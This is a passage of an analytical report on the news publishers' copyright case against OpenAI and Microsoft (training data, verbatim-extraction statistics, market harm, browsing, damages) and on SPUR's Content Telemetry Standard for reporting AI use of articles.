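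Whether ChatGPT's purpose is to deliver news depends on which part of the product Stein looks at. People use it to write code, plan meals and draft letters, and a model trained for all that has a purpose well beyond a newspaper's. But when someone asks it what happened in Port Ansel yesterday, it serves the same purpose as a newspaper. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises OpenAI's brief, which says the publishers confuse the two because ChatGPT can discuss current news only through its web browsing feature, not through training. OpenAI is right about how the technology works, and the distinction helps its defence of training, but it also means that the problem of sharing a newspaper's purpose lies mainly in web browsing.

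### How OpenAI obtained the articles

The publishers divide the copying into five stages, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*: acquisition, training, grounding, outputs, and a fifth that is redacted in the public version of their brief. Acquisition could matter even if training is fair use. In Bartz, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not, and Anthropic later settled with authors for $1.5 billion. Sag disagrees with treating acquisition as a separate use and would consider bad sources only under the fourth fair use factor.

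OpenAI took much of its text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages. The publishers say they never authorised the archive's copies of their articles, and that Common Crawl's terms require its users to obey the terms of the original sites. OpenAI answered in October that Common Crawl has its own robots.txt policy, that OpenAI filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist, and that it bypassed no paywalls. PPC Land cites reporting that Common Crawl captures paywalled articles because its crawler never runs the code that checks for a subscription, so OpenAI could have received such articles without bypassing a paywall itself.

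The publishers' most specific allegation is that OpenAI misused the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles, nearly everything the paper published between January 1987 and June 2007. OpenAI obtained the corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes text for language research. The licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development in linguistics.

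OpenAI says it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the corpus. That denial covers only one kind of training on one model, and parts of the brief are under seal, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI used the corpus in other ways. If OpenAI did use it in a commercial model, the Times would have a stronger complaint than it has about articles on the open web, because OpenAI would have been shown the corpus's terms.

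The publishers also say that OpenAI's software deliberately stripped bylines and copyright notices from articles while preparing them for training, which would breach the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. OpenAI replies that its scripts kept the readable text of each page and discarded the rest, and that no one designed them to hide ownership. It adds that if training is fair use, removing a notice could not have helped anyone infringe. If OpenAI wins on training, it will therefore probably defeat most of this claim too.

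### How often ChatGPT repeats an article

Much of the attention to the Times' 2023 complaint went to its examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from Times articles. OpenAI said at the time that the Times had manipulated its prompts to get them. Both sides have since run much larger tests, and OpenAI reports the results in its motion.

| Test | Who ran it | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
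| User conversations | OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles | 24 verbatim matches |
| Prompts about articles | OpenAI's expert | Collected more than 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen articles | No matches |
| Adversarial prompts | OpenAI's expert | Used more than 9,400 prompts to extract text from 19 articles, one per outlet | On average, 2.3% of the text |
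| Forced extraction | Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Used over 250 million prompts, non-public models and special settings | Partial matches for under 2.6% of articles, averaging under 4.4% of each |

The conversation logs are the best evidence of what ordinary users receive. They contained 24 matches in 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%, and the expert for the Times and the Daily News group found almost the same rate, 0.00011%. The longest passages that OpenAI reports from the publishers' searches were 29 and 43 words. The agreement between both sides' experts makes it hard to argue that people commonly use ChatGPT to read old Times articles for free.

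The rate looks especially small because most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with news. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation, the same rate would produce about 1,200 matches a week. More importantly, the count includes only verbatim text. A close paraphrase of the ferry story that followed its structure and borrowed its phrasing might infringe without showing up in the search.

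The test on 710 articles supports the same conclusion about ordinary use. The adversarial test is weaker evidence because it used only 19 articles, one from each outlet. The publishers' own test is far larger. OpenAI treats the results as a failure because even 250 million prompts recovered little of any article. But if the 2.6% rate held for the roughly six million articles in the Times's claim, the models could reproduce part of as many as 157,000 of them.

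The models therefore seem to retain some protected text, though normal users almost never see it. This helps OpenAI under Google Books, where the Second Circuit gave weight to what the public could read. OpenAI notes that the plaintiffs in that case lost even though their experts extracted 16% of a book from Google's snippets. The rarity of such output is a much weaker answer to the claim that copying six million articles into a training set required permission.

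### Whether ChatGPT has harmed the publishers

OpenAI says that the publishers have lost no readers to ChatGPT, and that even if they had, most such losses wouldn't count in law.

For the first claim, OpenAI relies mainly on Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. He used data on individuals to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites, and found no effect. There was too little such data for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he examined their overall traffic instead and again found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work but offered no study of their own showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic.

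Following individuals is a better method than comparing total traffic before and after ChatGPT, because total traffic also changes with elections, search engines and readers' habits. But people who take up ChatGPT may be unusually curious or active online and might have started reading more news anyway, which would hide a loss. OpenAI doesn't explain in its public brief how Goldfarb dealt with this. Visits also measure only part of the market, since a reader can keep visiting a site but decide that a subscription is no longer worth the money.

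OpenAI also points to the Times' success. The newspaper passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, its revenue has risen substantially since ChatGPT appeared, and it is on pace to reach its target of 15 million subscribers by the end of 2027. This growth rules out a disaster, but the Times could still have lost some sales. OpenAI adds that the articles in the case are mostly old. More than 95% of the Times' articles predate OpenAI's founding in late 2015 and two-thirds predate 1981, so learning their contents from a chatbot would hardly reduce demand for today's paper.

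The publishers say they don't have to prove a loss because the defendants must prove there is none. Their own evidence of loss is strongest against Microsoft, whose internal records show that people using Copilot clicked through to the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis sites less often than people using ordinary Bing search. The court papers redact the size of the drop. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers also quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question" instead of offering links.

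Another figure in the publishers' brief comes from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Its chief executive said that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, compared with 18 for Google. The ratio shows how little traffic publishers get in return, but it doesn't measure how many visits they lost, because many of those pages may never have been used in an answer.

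Even with good evidence of lost visits, the publishers would still face the problem that copyright doesn't protect facts. Someone who learns from Copilot that the Port Ansel ferries had eleven falsified inspections may not open the Times, but under Google Books, losing a reader who only wanted a fact usually doesn't count against fair use. The publishers need to show that chatbots replace the writing in their articles, through close summaries or copied passages, or persuade Stein that a product that supplies the facts from every story every day is different from a few snippets.

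### Market dilution and the withdrawn study

The publishers' other route is a newer theory called market dilution. Under this theory, AI systems trained on human writing can produce so much competing text that they damage the market for the originals, even if no single output copies anything. Vince Chhabria, the judge in Kadrey, proposed the theory and suggested that news might be especially vulnerable, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had barely argued the point.

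To show how cheap such a flood would be, the publishers calculated from OpenAI's published prices that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. They also describe Prism News, which has four employees and 200 AI-generated publications that pose as local newspapers and hobby sites.

The US Department of Justice calls the dilution theory deeply flawed. It says copyright protects a particular article and gives no one a right to be free of competition from other articles in the same genre. Sag also doubts the theory, which he regards as speculative and collective, though he accepts that indirect substitution for a work's expression may count in some circumstances. Chhabria himself acknowledged that no earlier case had been decided on such a theory.

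The argument also has a factual gap, because the $6,800 calculation shows that flooding the market is cheap, but not that the Times has lost any readers as a result. The publishers would also need to show that copying their work caused the flood. If the models could have written passable news without any news articles in their training data, they would have produced the same flood anyway. The publishers rely on the experts' admission to show that the copying was unnecessary, but that admission makes causation harder to prove. Still, a model that can generalise without news might write worse imitations of it.

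In October Stein barred the authors suing in class actions from using a study of market dilution, "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books". OpenAI lists the order on its page about the Times' lawsuit, but the order applies only to the authors' class actions. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) explains that Stein excluded the study and an expert report without opposition, four days after the authors had said they would stop relying on the study.

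OpenAI says the authors' lawyers funded the study and didn't disclose it. The authors and the researchers denied under oath that the lawyers had funded it, and Stein didn't decide who was right. The episode may have hurt the authors' credibility somewhat, but it doesn't affect the publishers' evidence on news. The publishers also claim harm from lost licence fees, which raises separate legal questions.

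### Browse and the implied licence

ChatGPT's web browsing feature, which OpenAI calls Browse, is a form of grounding. ChatGPT sends a search query to Microsoft's Bing, which returns links with short snippets. ChatGPT then requests the pages that look useful from the publishers' sites and takes excerpts from them for its answer.

OpenAI says this is fair use because it reads articles only to extract facts, doesn't show the excerpts to users, and limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer. It also says that in more than 96% of the cases of alleged copying, it received only a snippet from Bing and never requested the article. If so, most of the alleged full-page copies would drop out of the case against OpenAI. The claim also draws attention to Microsoft, whose crawler builds the index that supplies the snippets.

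The claim of a new purpose is harder to sustain for Browse than for training, because Browse fetches a particular article when someone wants to know what is in it, whereas in training that article is one of billions of documents.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued in a brief supporting neither side that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. The foundation has its own interest in the outcome, because Wikipedia lets anyone reuse its articles if they follow its licence, which requires giving credit. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, reports that the foundation wants chatbots to obey such licences when they fetch pages. The foundation also warned that an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten the open web, according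 to Bonk (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI*.

Wikimedia's distinction is sensible, but it depends on whether Browse reproduces pages, which is disputed. OpenAI says it doesn't and that Browse answers in its own words. If Stein agrees, the case against Browse rests on the temporary copies ChatGPT makes while preparing an answer. If he finds that the answers closely follow the articles, OpenAI's argument about facts is much weaker.

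The publishers' motion seeks judgment on grounding and outputs against Microsoft only. They say the same issues are not ready for decision against OpenAI until Stein resolves a pending sanctions motion, a request to penalise a party for its conduct in the lawsuit. However, OpenAI has asked for judgment on Browse in its own motion, so he may have to consider it anyway.

OpenAI argues that even if Browse's copying wasn't fair use, the publishers permitted it by failing to object. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that the software agent that fetches pages for Browse was called ChatGPT-User and would obey robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may fetch. A website could have refused the agent access by adding two lines to that file. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, on 1 April 2023, but the Times waited nearly a year before it blocked the agent.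 In April 2024 it added a "hard block", under which its servers refuse the agent's requests instead of relying on robots.txt.

Search engines have long copied pages unless a site tells them not to. In Field v. Google, a Nevada court accepted in 2006 that a website owner who knew how to refuse Google's stored copies, but didn't, had given Google an implied license to them. OpenAI can also show that many publishers understood this system. Reuters Institute research that it cites found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking its crawlers by the end of 2023.

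The publishers reply that copyright isn't an "opt out" system, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. Associated Press v. Meltwater, a 2013 decision from Stein's own court, helps them. The judge refused to infer that a publisher had licensed a news-clipping service merely because it hadn't used robots.txt to shut the service out. OpenAI says the judge wrongly assumed robots.txt could only admit or exclude all crawlers. OpenAI uses separate agents for training and browsing, so a publisher can refuse one and accept the other.

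That is a fair distinction, but an implied licence from the Times is still doubtful. OpenAI says it and the Times spent 2023 negotiating over how ChatGPT would display Times content. A company that is negotiating to pay for a use should suspect that the owner doesn't mean to give it away, even if the proposed deal covered more than Browse was already doing. After the Times sued on 27 December 2023, OpenAI could hardly have inferred its consent. The argument also doesn't apply to training, because it covers only copies that Browse made before the publishers blocked it.

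### What damages might amount to

An American copyright owner can ask for statutory damages instead of proving its actual losses. The minimum is normally $750 for each work infringed and the maximum is $30,000, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total depends heavily on what counts as one work.

The Times has put 6,030,928 articles in its claim, dating from 1928, the earliest year still in copyright when it sued, to 2024. If each article is a separate work, the minimum is:

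6,030,928 × $750 = about $4.5 billion

The Copyright Act also provides that all the parts of a compilation count as one work for this purpose. If each daily issue is a compilation, there are far fewer works. The years from 1928 to 2024 contain about 35,430 days, so at one issue a day the minimum is:

35,430 × $750 = about $27 million

The counting rule changes the total about 170-fold, though neither figure is a forecast. The lower figure is less than the $36.7 million that the Times has already spent on AI litigation. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages should be counted per article, which OpenAI disputes. In a 2010 case about music albums, Bryant v. Media Right Productions, the Second Circuit considered whether the copyright owner had issued the works separately or together. That approach could favour the Times for articles it published individually online, and OpenAI for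 the majority that first appeared in a printed newspaper.

An owner can usually claim statutory damages only for works it registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the publishers' articles and says many of them never appeared in its training data. The five news plaintiffs together claim more than 10.8 million works, but OpenAI says their own experts found that only 6.3 million of them, about 58%, were used in training. If the same share applied to the Times, which it may not, its minimum statutory damages, counted per article, would fall to about $2.6 billion.

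The Times is also asking for judgment now only on articles that pass a strict matching test. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy. In the ferry story, "the operator falsified" would be one such sequence and "operator falsified eleven" the next. The two texts must also share a run of 16 words. The test excludes quotations, which the Times may not own and which other newspapers may also have printed. Articles that fail the test remain in the case, but the Times would have to persuade a jury that OpenAI or Microsoft copied them.

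## What SPUR's standard records and who has reason to adopt it

The Times' lawsuit is mostly about articles that OpenAI and Microsoft have already copied, while SPUR's Content Telemetry Standard covers how AI systems use articles from now on. Under the standard, an AI company would automatically send a publisher a short record, the "telemetry", each time its system fetched an article, drew on it for an answer, credited it or sent a reader to it. The standard is voluntary, and no AI developer had committed to it when SPUR published version 1.0 in early October.

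### Why SPUR began with reporting

Publishers have so far sold AI licences without knowing how much the buyer would use. David Buttle, SPUR's co-founder, was heavily involved in the Financial Times' deal with OpenAI. He told the media journalist Ulrike Langer in July that early deals like it were not built around usage data. The AI company can track which articles its systems fetch, how often and for what purpose, but the publisher has to agree a price without that information.

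Amazon reportedly pays the Times at least $20 million a year for its licence, but the Times can't work out what that comes to per answer unless Amazon reports how many answers use its journalism. At $20 million, the rate would be 20 cents an answer for 100 million answers a year, or a fifth of a cent for 10 billion. Both counts are hypothetical, and nobody outside the two companies knows the real one.

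SPUR wants common reporting first and fair deals afterwards. In its FAQ, it says it wants a "transparent flow of data" so that owners who choose to license can get a fair return. When the draft standard came out, Jon Slade, the Financial Times' chief executive, told Press Gazette that AI companies would benefit too, because publishers that can see what is useful to an AI system's users will produce better work.

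Slade's argument is a little optimistic. A count of uses shows what people ask about, but not what the reporting cost or how much the public needed it. The Port Ansel investigation took five months, but each use of it would generate the same kind of record as a use of a recipe. A publisher that relied heavily on these counts when deciding what to commission might well choose more recipes.

Academic publishers share this problem. They have long measured the value of their articles by downloads and page views, but AI agents now pass on the contents without the reader visiting the publisher's site. NISO's *Workshops Highlight Standards Needed for Tracking Provenance, Attribution, and Usage* (2026) describes meetings on the subject that NISO, an American information standards body, held in May with Cambridge University Press and COUNTER, which sets rules for counting the use of online research.

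Better data, even a precise count of uses, would not give a publisher the power to refuse those uses or make anyone pay for them. Buttle called the standard a "first step", which seems right.

### From the June draft to version 1.0

SPUR published a draft of the standard on the code-sharing site GitHub on 12 June 2026. Press Gazette gave 10 July as the deadline for comments, but Digiday later gave 24 July, so SPUR probably extended it. Version 1.0 followed on 2 October. Granger (2026) reported in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* that the founders called it a "market first".

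SPUR announced the Times as a member ten days later, so any influence the Times gains over the standard through membership will mostly affect later versions.

SPUR expanded the standard to cover images, video and audio as well as text, one of the main changes since the draft, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*. SPUR also made the format easier to combine with C2PA, a system for attaching a record of origin to a media file. It changed the draft's term "displayed" to "presented", presumably because a voice assistant doesn't display anything.

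### The five events

Each record describes one of five events. The first is an AI system obtaining an article, and the last is whatever the user does with the answer.

| Event | What happens | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The AI system obtains the article from the publisher's site or a stored copy | The AI company, and the publisher if its own site supplied the page |
| Grounded | The system loads text from the article into the model's context | The AI company |
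| Cited | The answer refers to the article | The AI company and the user |
| Presented | The user is shown the article's content or a reference to it | The AI company and the user |
| Engaged | The user clicks, copies, shares or otherwise acts on it | The AI company, and the publisher if a click leads to its site |

The difference between retrieval and grounding matters most for payment. An AI system often fetches far more than it uses. OpenAttribution's *Know when AI uses your content* gives the example of an agent that fetches 30 articles and loads only three into its context. Charging per fetch would mean charging for 27 articles that had no effect on the answer. Per-fetch charging would also miss most uses of a stored copy, whereas the standard calls for a new grounding record for each conversation that draws on the copy.

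OpenAttribution is a non-profit standards body whose telemetry format closely resembles SPUR's. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, also directs OpenAttribution, according to his speaker profile at The Digital Voice. The two formats have the same stages and the same names for levels of reporting, so OpenAttribution's documentation is a good guide to what a SPUR record looks like, although the field names in SPUR's version 1.0 may differ.

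A basic record in OpenAttribution's format contains an identification number, the type of event, the time, the article's web address and the role of whoever reported the event. A session number links all the records from one conversation. A grounding record can add how many tokens the system loaded and whether they came from a stored copy. A citation record can add whether the answer quoted or paraphrased the article, at what length and how prominently.

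The AI company can also choose how much to reveal about the conversation. OpenAttribution's *Glossary* defines four privacy levels. The record can contain the user's question and the model's answer, a summary, only the category of question, or nothing beyond the content involved. The last level protects users best, but Slade's editors would learn only that people used an article, not why.

### Where the records go

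SPUR's separate *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, published as a preview alongside the draft, covers delivery. It requires an AI company to send a record of each event, in real time, to a destination the publisher chooses, so a monthly total would not be enough. The records can pass through an intermediary that shows each publisher only its own, so the Times would not learn how often an assistant used the Guardian's content.

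However, the preview has only one grade, "Compliant", and a company can earn it by reporting at any level. The lowest level covers only retrievals. An AI company could therefore comply while leaving out grounding, the event that publishers most need to know about, and reporting mainly retrievals that the publishers' own servers may already have logged.

SPUR leaves the reporting requirement to the licence, which can make reporting a condition of using the articles and specify the level. The sample terms in the profile require grounding records at the lowest privacy level. A publisher can also put a small file on its website listing where to send records, but the file can't oblige anyone to send them. The standard is therefore most useful to a publisher that already has a buyer willing to sign a contract, and of little use against a company that takes articles without permission.

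### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant at 8:14 one morning whether the Port Ansel ferries are safe. The assistant obtains three articles: the Times' investigation, a report in the (equally fictional) *Port Ansel Courier* that the operator has suspended two routes, and a travel site's guide to the harbour. It loads passages from the first two into the model's context, but nothing from the guide. The answer mentions the falsified inspections and the suspended routes but links only to the Times, and the user clicks the link.

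The assistant's maker would send eight records:

| Time | Event | Article | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:14:01 | Retrieved | Times investigation | From the Times' site |
| 08:14:01 | Retrieved | *Courier* report | From a stored copy |
| 08:14:02 | Retrieved | Harbour guide | From the travel site |
| 08:14:03 | Grounded | Times investigation | 1,900 tokens |
| 08:14:03 | Grounded | *Courier* report | 700 tokens |
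| 08:14:06 | Cited | Times investigation | Paraphrase of 35 tokens |
| 08:14:06 | Presented | Times investigation | Link under the answer |
| 08:14:20 | Engaged | Times investigation | Click on the link |

The Times receives five of these, the *Courier* two and the travel site one. The *Courier* learns the most, because without the records it could not have known that its reporting had been used. The assistant worked from a stored copy, so the *Courier*'s server logged nothing that morning, and the answer did not name the paper.

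The standard doesn't set prices, but a licence could attach one to each event. The prices below are invented and are in US cents.

| Event | Price | Times | *Courier* | Travel site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grounded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cited | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Presented | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Engaged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.0** | **0.6** | **0.1** |

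The click is free in this scheme because the Times can show the visitor advertising or sell them a subscription. If ten thousand people asked the same question and the assistant handled each request the same way, the Times would earn $100, the *Courier* $60 and the travel site $10.

Publishers could agree on the format and still disagree about which events should cost money. Suppose the licences instead charged only for presentation, at 1.7 cents each time. The AI company would pay the same total, but all of it would go to the Times. The *Courier* would get nothing for the information about the suspended routes. Small publishers whose facts go into answers uncredited would do better if licences charged for grounding, while a famous newspaper that assistants often cite might prefer to be paid for presentation.

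### Training is not covered

*Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) quotes SPUR's announcement that the standard is for "AI agents and model builders". None of the standard's five events covers training, despite the mention of model builders. A publisher's server could log a training crawler's visit as a retrieval, but the standard has no event for adding the article to a training set or fine-tuning a model on it.

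Part of the reason is technical, since nobody can reliably trace an answer back to one article in the training data. But a company could more simply report which articles it had put in a training set and when. The lawsuit shows that this is possible, because the publishers' experts have matched millions of articles to OpenAI's training data. An AI company would be reluctant to volunteer such a list, since it would give evidence to people who might sue.

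The standard therefore does not address the Times' largest claim, which concerns past training. It is much more relevant to the disputes over ChatGPT's web browsing and Perplexity, because both involve grounding, but even there it can help only with future use.

### Checking reports that the AI company writes

An AI company that pays per event would itself report the events it is billed for. As Langer points out, the draft acknowledges that four of the five events have no independent observer. Only retrieval has a built-in check. In OpenAttribution's version, the AI system can attach a number to its request for a page, and the publisher's server records the same number. The publisher can then spot a logged fetch that has no matching report.

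This check fails if the AI system gets the text from somewhere else. For example, when ChatGPT's browsing feature relies on a Bing snippet without requesting the page, the Times' servers have no request to match.

Digital signatures don't solve the problem either, because they prove which company sent a record, but not that the record is true or that the company reported every event. An AI company could sign accurate records of nine events and leave out a tenth.

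The draft slightly understates how well publishers can check clicks, because a user who follows a link arrives at the publisher's site, where the publisher can count the visit. Publishers can also partly check citations. The Times could put a thousand questions to an assistant, count the answers that cited its articles, and compare that count with the number of citation records it received. If 800 answers cited the Times and only 720 records arrived, the AI company would be failing to report about 10% of citations. Grounding is harder to test, though exclusive stories offer one way. If an assistant mentioned the eleven falsified inspections before any other outlet reported them, it must have used the Times' article or a copy of it. A dishonest company might recognise the test accounts and report their conversations perfectly, so publishers would have to disguise the accounts.

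Buttle acknowledges the problem. He told Langer that publishers should negotiate audit rights in their licences and have independent firms check the numbers. He compared licensing to online advertising, where fraud was once rampant but fell after checking became routine. But advertisers could threaten to take their money elsewhere if a website inflated its figures. Under an AI licence, the AI company both writes the report and pays the publisher, so a cheated publisher would have to threaten to withdraw its articles, and the company might keep using them anyway.

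SPUR has set up a technical committee on "auditing and evidencing", which was due to meet for the first time on 15 October. FuzeBox AI (2026), which says SPUR named it a founding co-author of the committee, describes the committee's task as defining how publishers can independently confirm what AI companies report. Until the committee produces a working method, the records could show a publisher roughly which articles AI systems use, but they would be a weak basis for an invoice.

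### Who has agreed to use it

Three smaller companies, TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, have told SPUR that they plan to build the standard into their products. All three work between publishers and AI companies, selling licences or licensing technology. Microsoft attended a feedback event in London, as did Fastly, which delivers web pages for other companies' sites. Buttle said SPUR had deliberately started with these intermediaries and would move on to the AI developers.

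The developers matter most, because only they can report grounding. In October SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join a new Licensing Advisory Board. Springer expected the board to have about 20 members and to meet for the first time that month. SPUR said the board would let organisations that license journalism for AI, or that run the technical systems between publishers and AI, help shape the standards. Joining would not commit a company to using the telemetry standard.

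None of the five had confirmed when Springer described the plan in early October. Google said only that it "frequently" talks to SPUR and similar groups, and the others did not respond to questions. By early December, there was no public sign that any had joined. SPUR has also said it plans trials with technology and AI companies, but Springer didn't name any.

In July, Buttle spoke of "super interesting conversations with the largest players". "By no means did OpenAI come and comment on our standard," Springer said three months later, adding that the company knew about it.

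### Why an AI company might not bother

Springer himself gave one of the best reasons to doubt that AI developers will adopt the standard. According to Abu-Fadel, he said a developer can use free credits from services such as Exa or Parallel, which scrape web pages and supply the text to AI systems. A start-up that can get news text this way almost immediately has little reason to spend months negotiating a licence and then build a system to report its own use.

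SPUR's members are trying to make scraping harder. Some have been simulating scraper attacks on their own sites to find out which defences work, and Buttle told Digiday that they plan to publish a version of the results. He also wants publishers to identify companies whose business depends on infringement. These efforts could do more for adoption than the standard itself, because companies won't pay for reliable access while they can get it for free by scraping.

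Buttle's commercial argument depends on that change. He predicts that an AI company unwilling to share usage data will be "unlikely to be able to access the most valuable IP on the internet". But when Louis Dreyfus, Le Monde's chief executive, doubted that SPUR could do anything for a publisher with its own deals, Buttle said of OpenAI, "They will use his content regardless of whether he signs that deal." If AI companies can use Le Monde's work whether or not it signs a deal, they lose nothing by refusing to share usage data. The two statements are consistent if the first describes a future with better blocking or stricter courts and the second describes the present, but adoption would then have to wait for that future.

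The companies also have alternatives that suit them better. In court, OpenAI treats robots.txt as an adequate way for publishers to refuse access, and obeying that file doesn't require OpenAI to tell anyone what it did with the pages it was allowed to fetch. Springer said that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun introducing their own usage reporting. Google is also testing payments to publishers whose work contributes to its AI answers. If Google designs its own reports, it can leave out whatever it prefers not to share, and publishers couldn't easily compare them with Microsoft's. This may threaten SPUR more than outright refusal, since many publishers would probably accept partial reports if complete ones weren't available. When it joined SPUR, the Times said it wanted to prevent this kind of reporting.

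Paul Sweeting, who writes about copyright and technology, thinks SPUR has the right aim but may be too late. He compares it with the DVD. Hollywood studios controlled the licence for the discs' encryption, so manufacturers whose players showed Hollywood films had to accept the studios' terms, including on what the players could do. People soon broke the encryption and copied films, but the licence still ensured that every disc worked in every player, which helped to create a hugely profitable market. The studios had developed the format with the hardware makers, but news publishers are proposing rules after AI companies have built their systems and shaped their users' habits.

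The studios also had technical control that SPUR's reporting format doesn't provide. A DVD player couldn't play the film without the studios' key, but an assistant can answer questions just as well without sending telemetry. To gain that control, SPUR's members would have to make their articles unavailable to any system that didn't report, including through stored copies and scraping services as well as crawlers that identify themselves.

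Sweeting was sceptical of SPUR in March, when it had five British members and seemed to duplicate other projects, but he has since become more impressed by its progress. He still doubts that AI developers will change how they work without an outside incentive, especially while investors are pressing them to earn back what they have spent.

### Overlap with other schemes

SPUR is one of several groups writing technical rules for AI and web content. Their schemes mostly serve different purposes, so an AI company has less reason to wait and see which ones survive.

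Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a website state its terms in a form that software can read. *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (Creative Commons, 2025) explains that these terms can include credit, a fee for each crawl or a fee for each "inference", which is each time a model uses the content to produce an answer. The RSL Collective (2025) published version 1.0 in December 2025 and says more than 1,500 organisations endorse it. The Guardian and the Associated Press are among them. Both are also founding members of SPUR, so they apparently don't see RSL and SPUR as rivals.

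SPUR's standard complements RSL. A publisher can't easily collect a fee per inference without a count of inferences, which grounding records supply. RSL's format also has a place for reporting requirements, where a publisher can cite SPUR's profile and require telemetry as a condition of the licence.

IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, has a framework called CoMP that is meant to ensure an AI company has a commercial agreement with a publisher before it crawls the publisher's site. Digiday contrasts this with SPUR's standard, which concentrates on what happens after a system has taken in the content.

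The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences, which covers how websites can state which uses of their content they permit. One proposal, *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Romm and Tremante, 2025), expired on 4 April 2026. IETF drafts lapse after about six months unless someone renews them, so the expiry is little evidence of whether the group will succeed. The IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, publishes advice on opting out of AI use. The second version of that advice adds two protocols that appeared in late 2025 and a list of crawler names to put in robots.txt. The IPTC is still calling for a formal global standard.

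A publisher that wanted all of these functions would use an IETF or IPTC method to state its preferences, RSL to state its price, CoMP to arrange access and SPUR's format to receive reports. These don't conflict, but an AI company would have to build support for each, and so far the pressure to do so comes mainly from people seeking payment.

### What could push adoption besides lawsuits

Buttle expects the strongest push to come from an American court ruling on grounding. A contract could require the records sooner, because it needs only one willing buyer. When the Amazon licence comes up for renewal, the Times could ask for records at the grounding level and a right to audit them. Amazon already pays for Times articles, so it presumably has less to fear from an accurate count than a company that doesn't. If Amazon built the reporting system for the Times, it could extend it to other publishers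 at little extra cost. Nothing public indicates that the Times has asked for this, or that any existing licence between a large AI developer and a publisher requires reports in SPUR's format.

Intermediaries could also make reporting a condition of access. OpenAttribution says that marketplaces and the networks that deliver web pages are moving towards admitting only AI agents that declare they will report. It names no examples and has an interest in encouraging the trend. Still, a network such as Fastly carries traffic for many sites, so turning away bots that don't report would have far more effect if Fastly did it than if one newspaper did.

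Legislators could require some of this directly. Sulzberger has asked them to require identified bots and reports of use. A ban on stealth bots, which are crawlers that disguise who runs them, would make retrieval reports easier to check because the publisher could match every fetch to a company. But it wouldn't show what happened to the article afterwards, so only a law on reporting use would cover grounding. Sweeting notes that laws requiring a particular technical standard have a poor record, so a general duty to report, with SPUR's format as one acceptable way of meeting it, might work better.

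Before the summit between the European Union and Canada in Montreal on 29 and 30 October, seven publisher groups also asked the leaders to act on AI search summaries and backed SPUR's telemetry standard. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they wanted the summit's declaration to include a pledge on monitoring how AI uses news. Such a pledge would not oblige Google or OpenAI to send any records, but it could give officials a reason to study the subject. If they do, SPUR has a finished format to show them.

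## Whether lost licence fees count as harm in a fair use case

AI licences earn publishers money and may also help them in court. Under the fourth fair use factor, judges consider how copying affects the market for the copied work. If AI companies regularly pay for news, the Times can argue that OpenAI's unpaid copying deprived it of licence fees as well as readers. Its Amazon deal could serve as evidence of a licensing market, and SPUR could help that market work. A court that recognised the market would be more likely to make OpenAI pay.

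OpenAI replies that this reasoning is circular, and the precedents that bind Judge Stein give it considerable support, at least on training.

### Why the argument looks circular

Suppose Amazon pays to train on the Port Ansel ferry story and OpenAI trains on it without paying. The Times says it lost the fee OpenAI should have paid. But OpenAI owed a fee only if its copying was not fair use, and that depends partly on whether the copying harmed the Times. Treating the lost fee as proof of harm is therefore circular, because it assumes that OpenAI needed permission.

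Counting every lost licence fee as harm would weigh against every fair use defence. A critic who quotes two lines of a novel in a review could have offered the novelist $50 for them, so by this reasoning the novelist has lost $50. But courts can't sensibly ignore lost fees altogether. A songwriter may earn much of her income by licensing songs to films, and a studio that used one without paying would hurt her even if her record sales didn't fall.

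Courts therefore need a way to tell which lost fees count. In 1994 the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Stein, looked at what kind of market the copyright owner had. Since 2006 it has also looked closely at what kind of use the copier made of the work.

### Texaco and the photocopying licence

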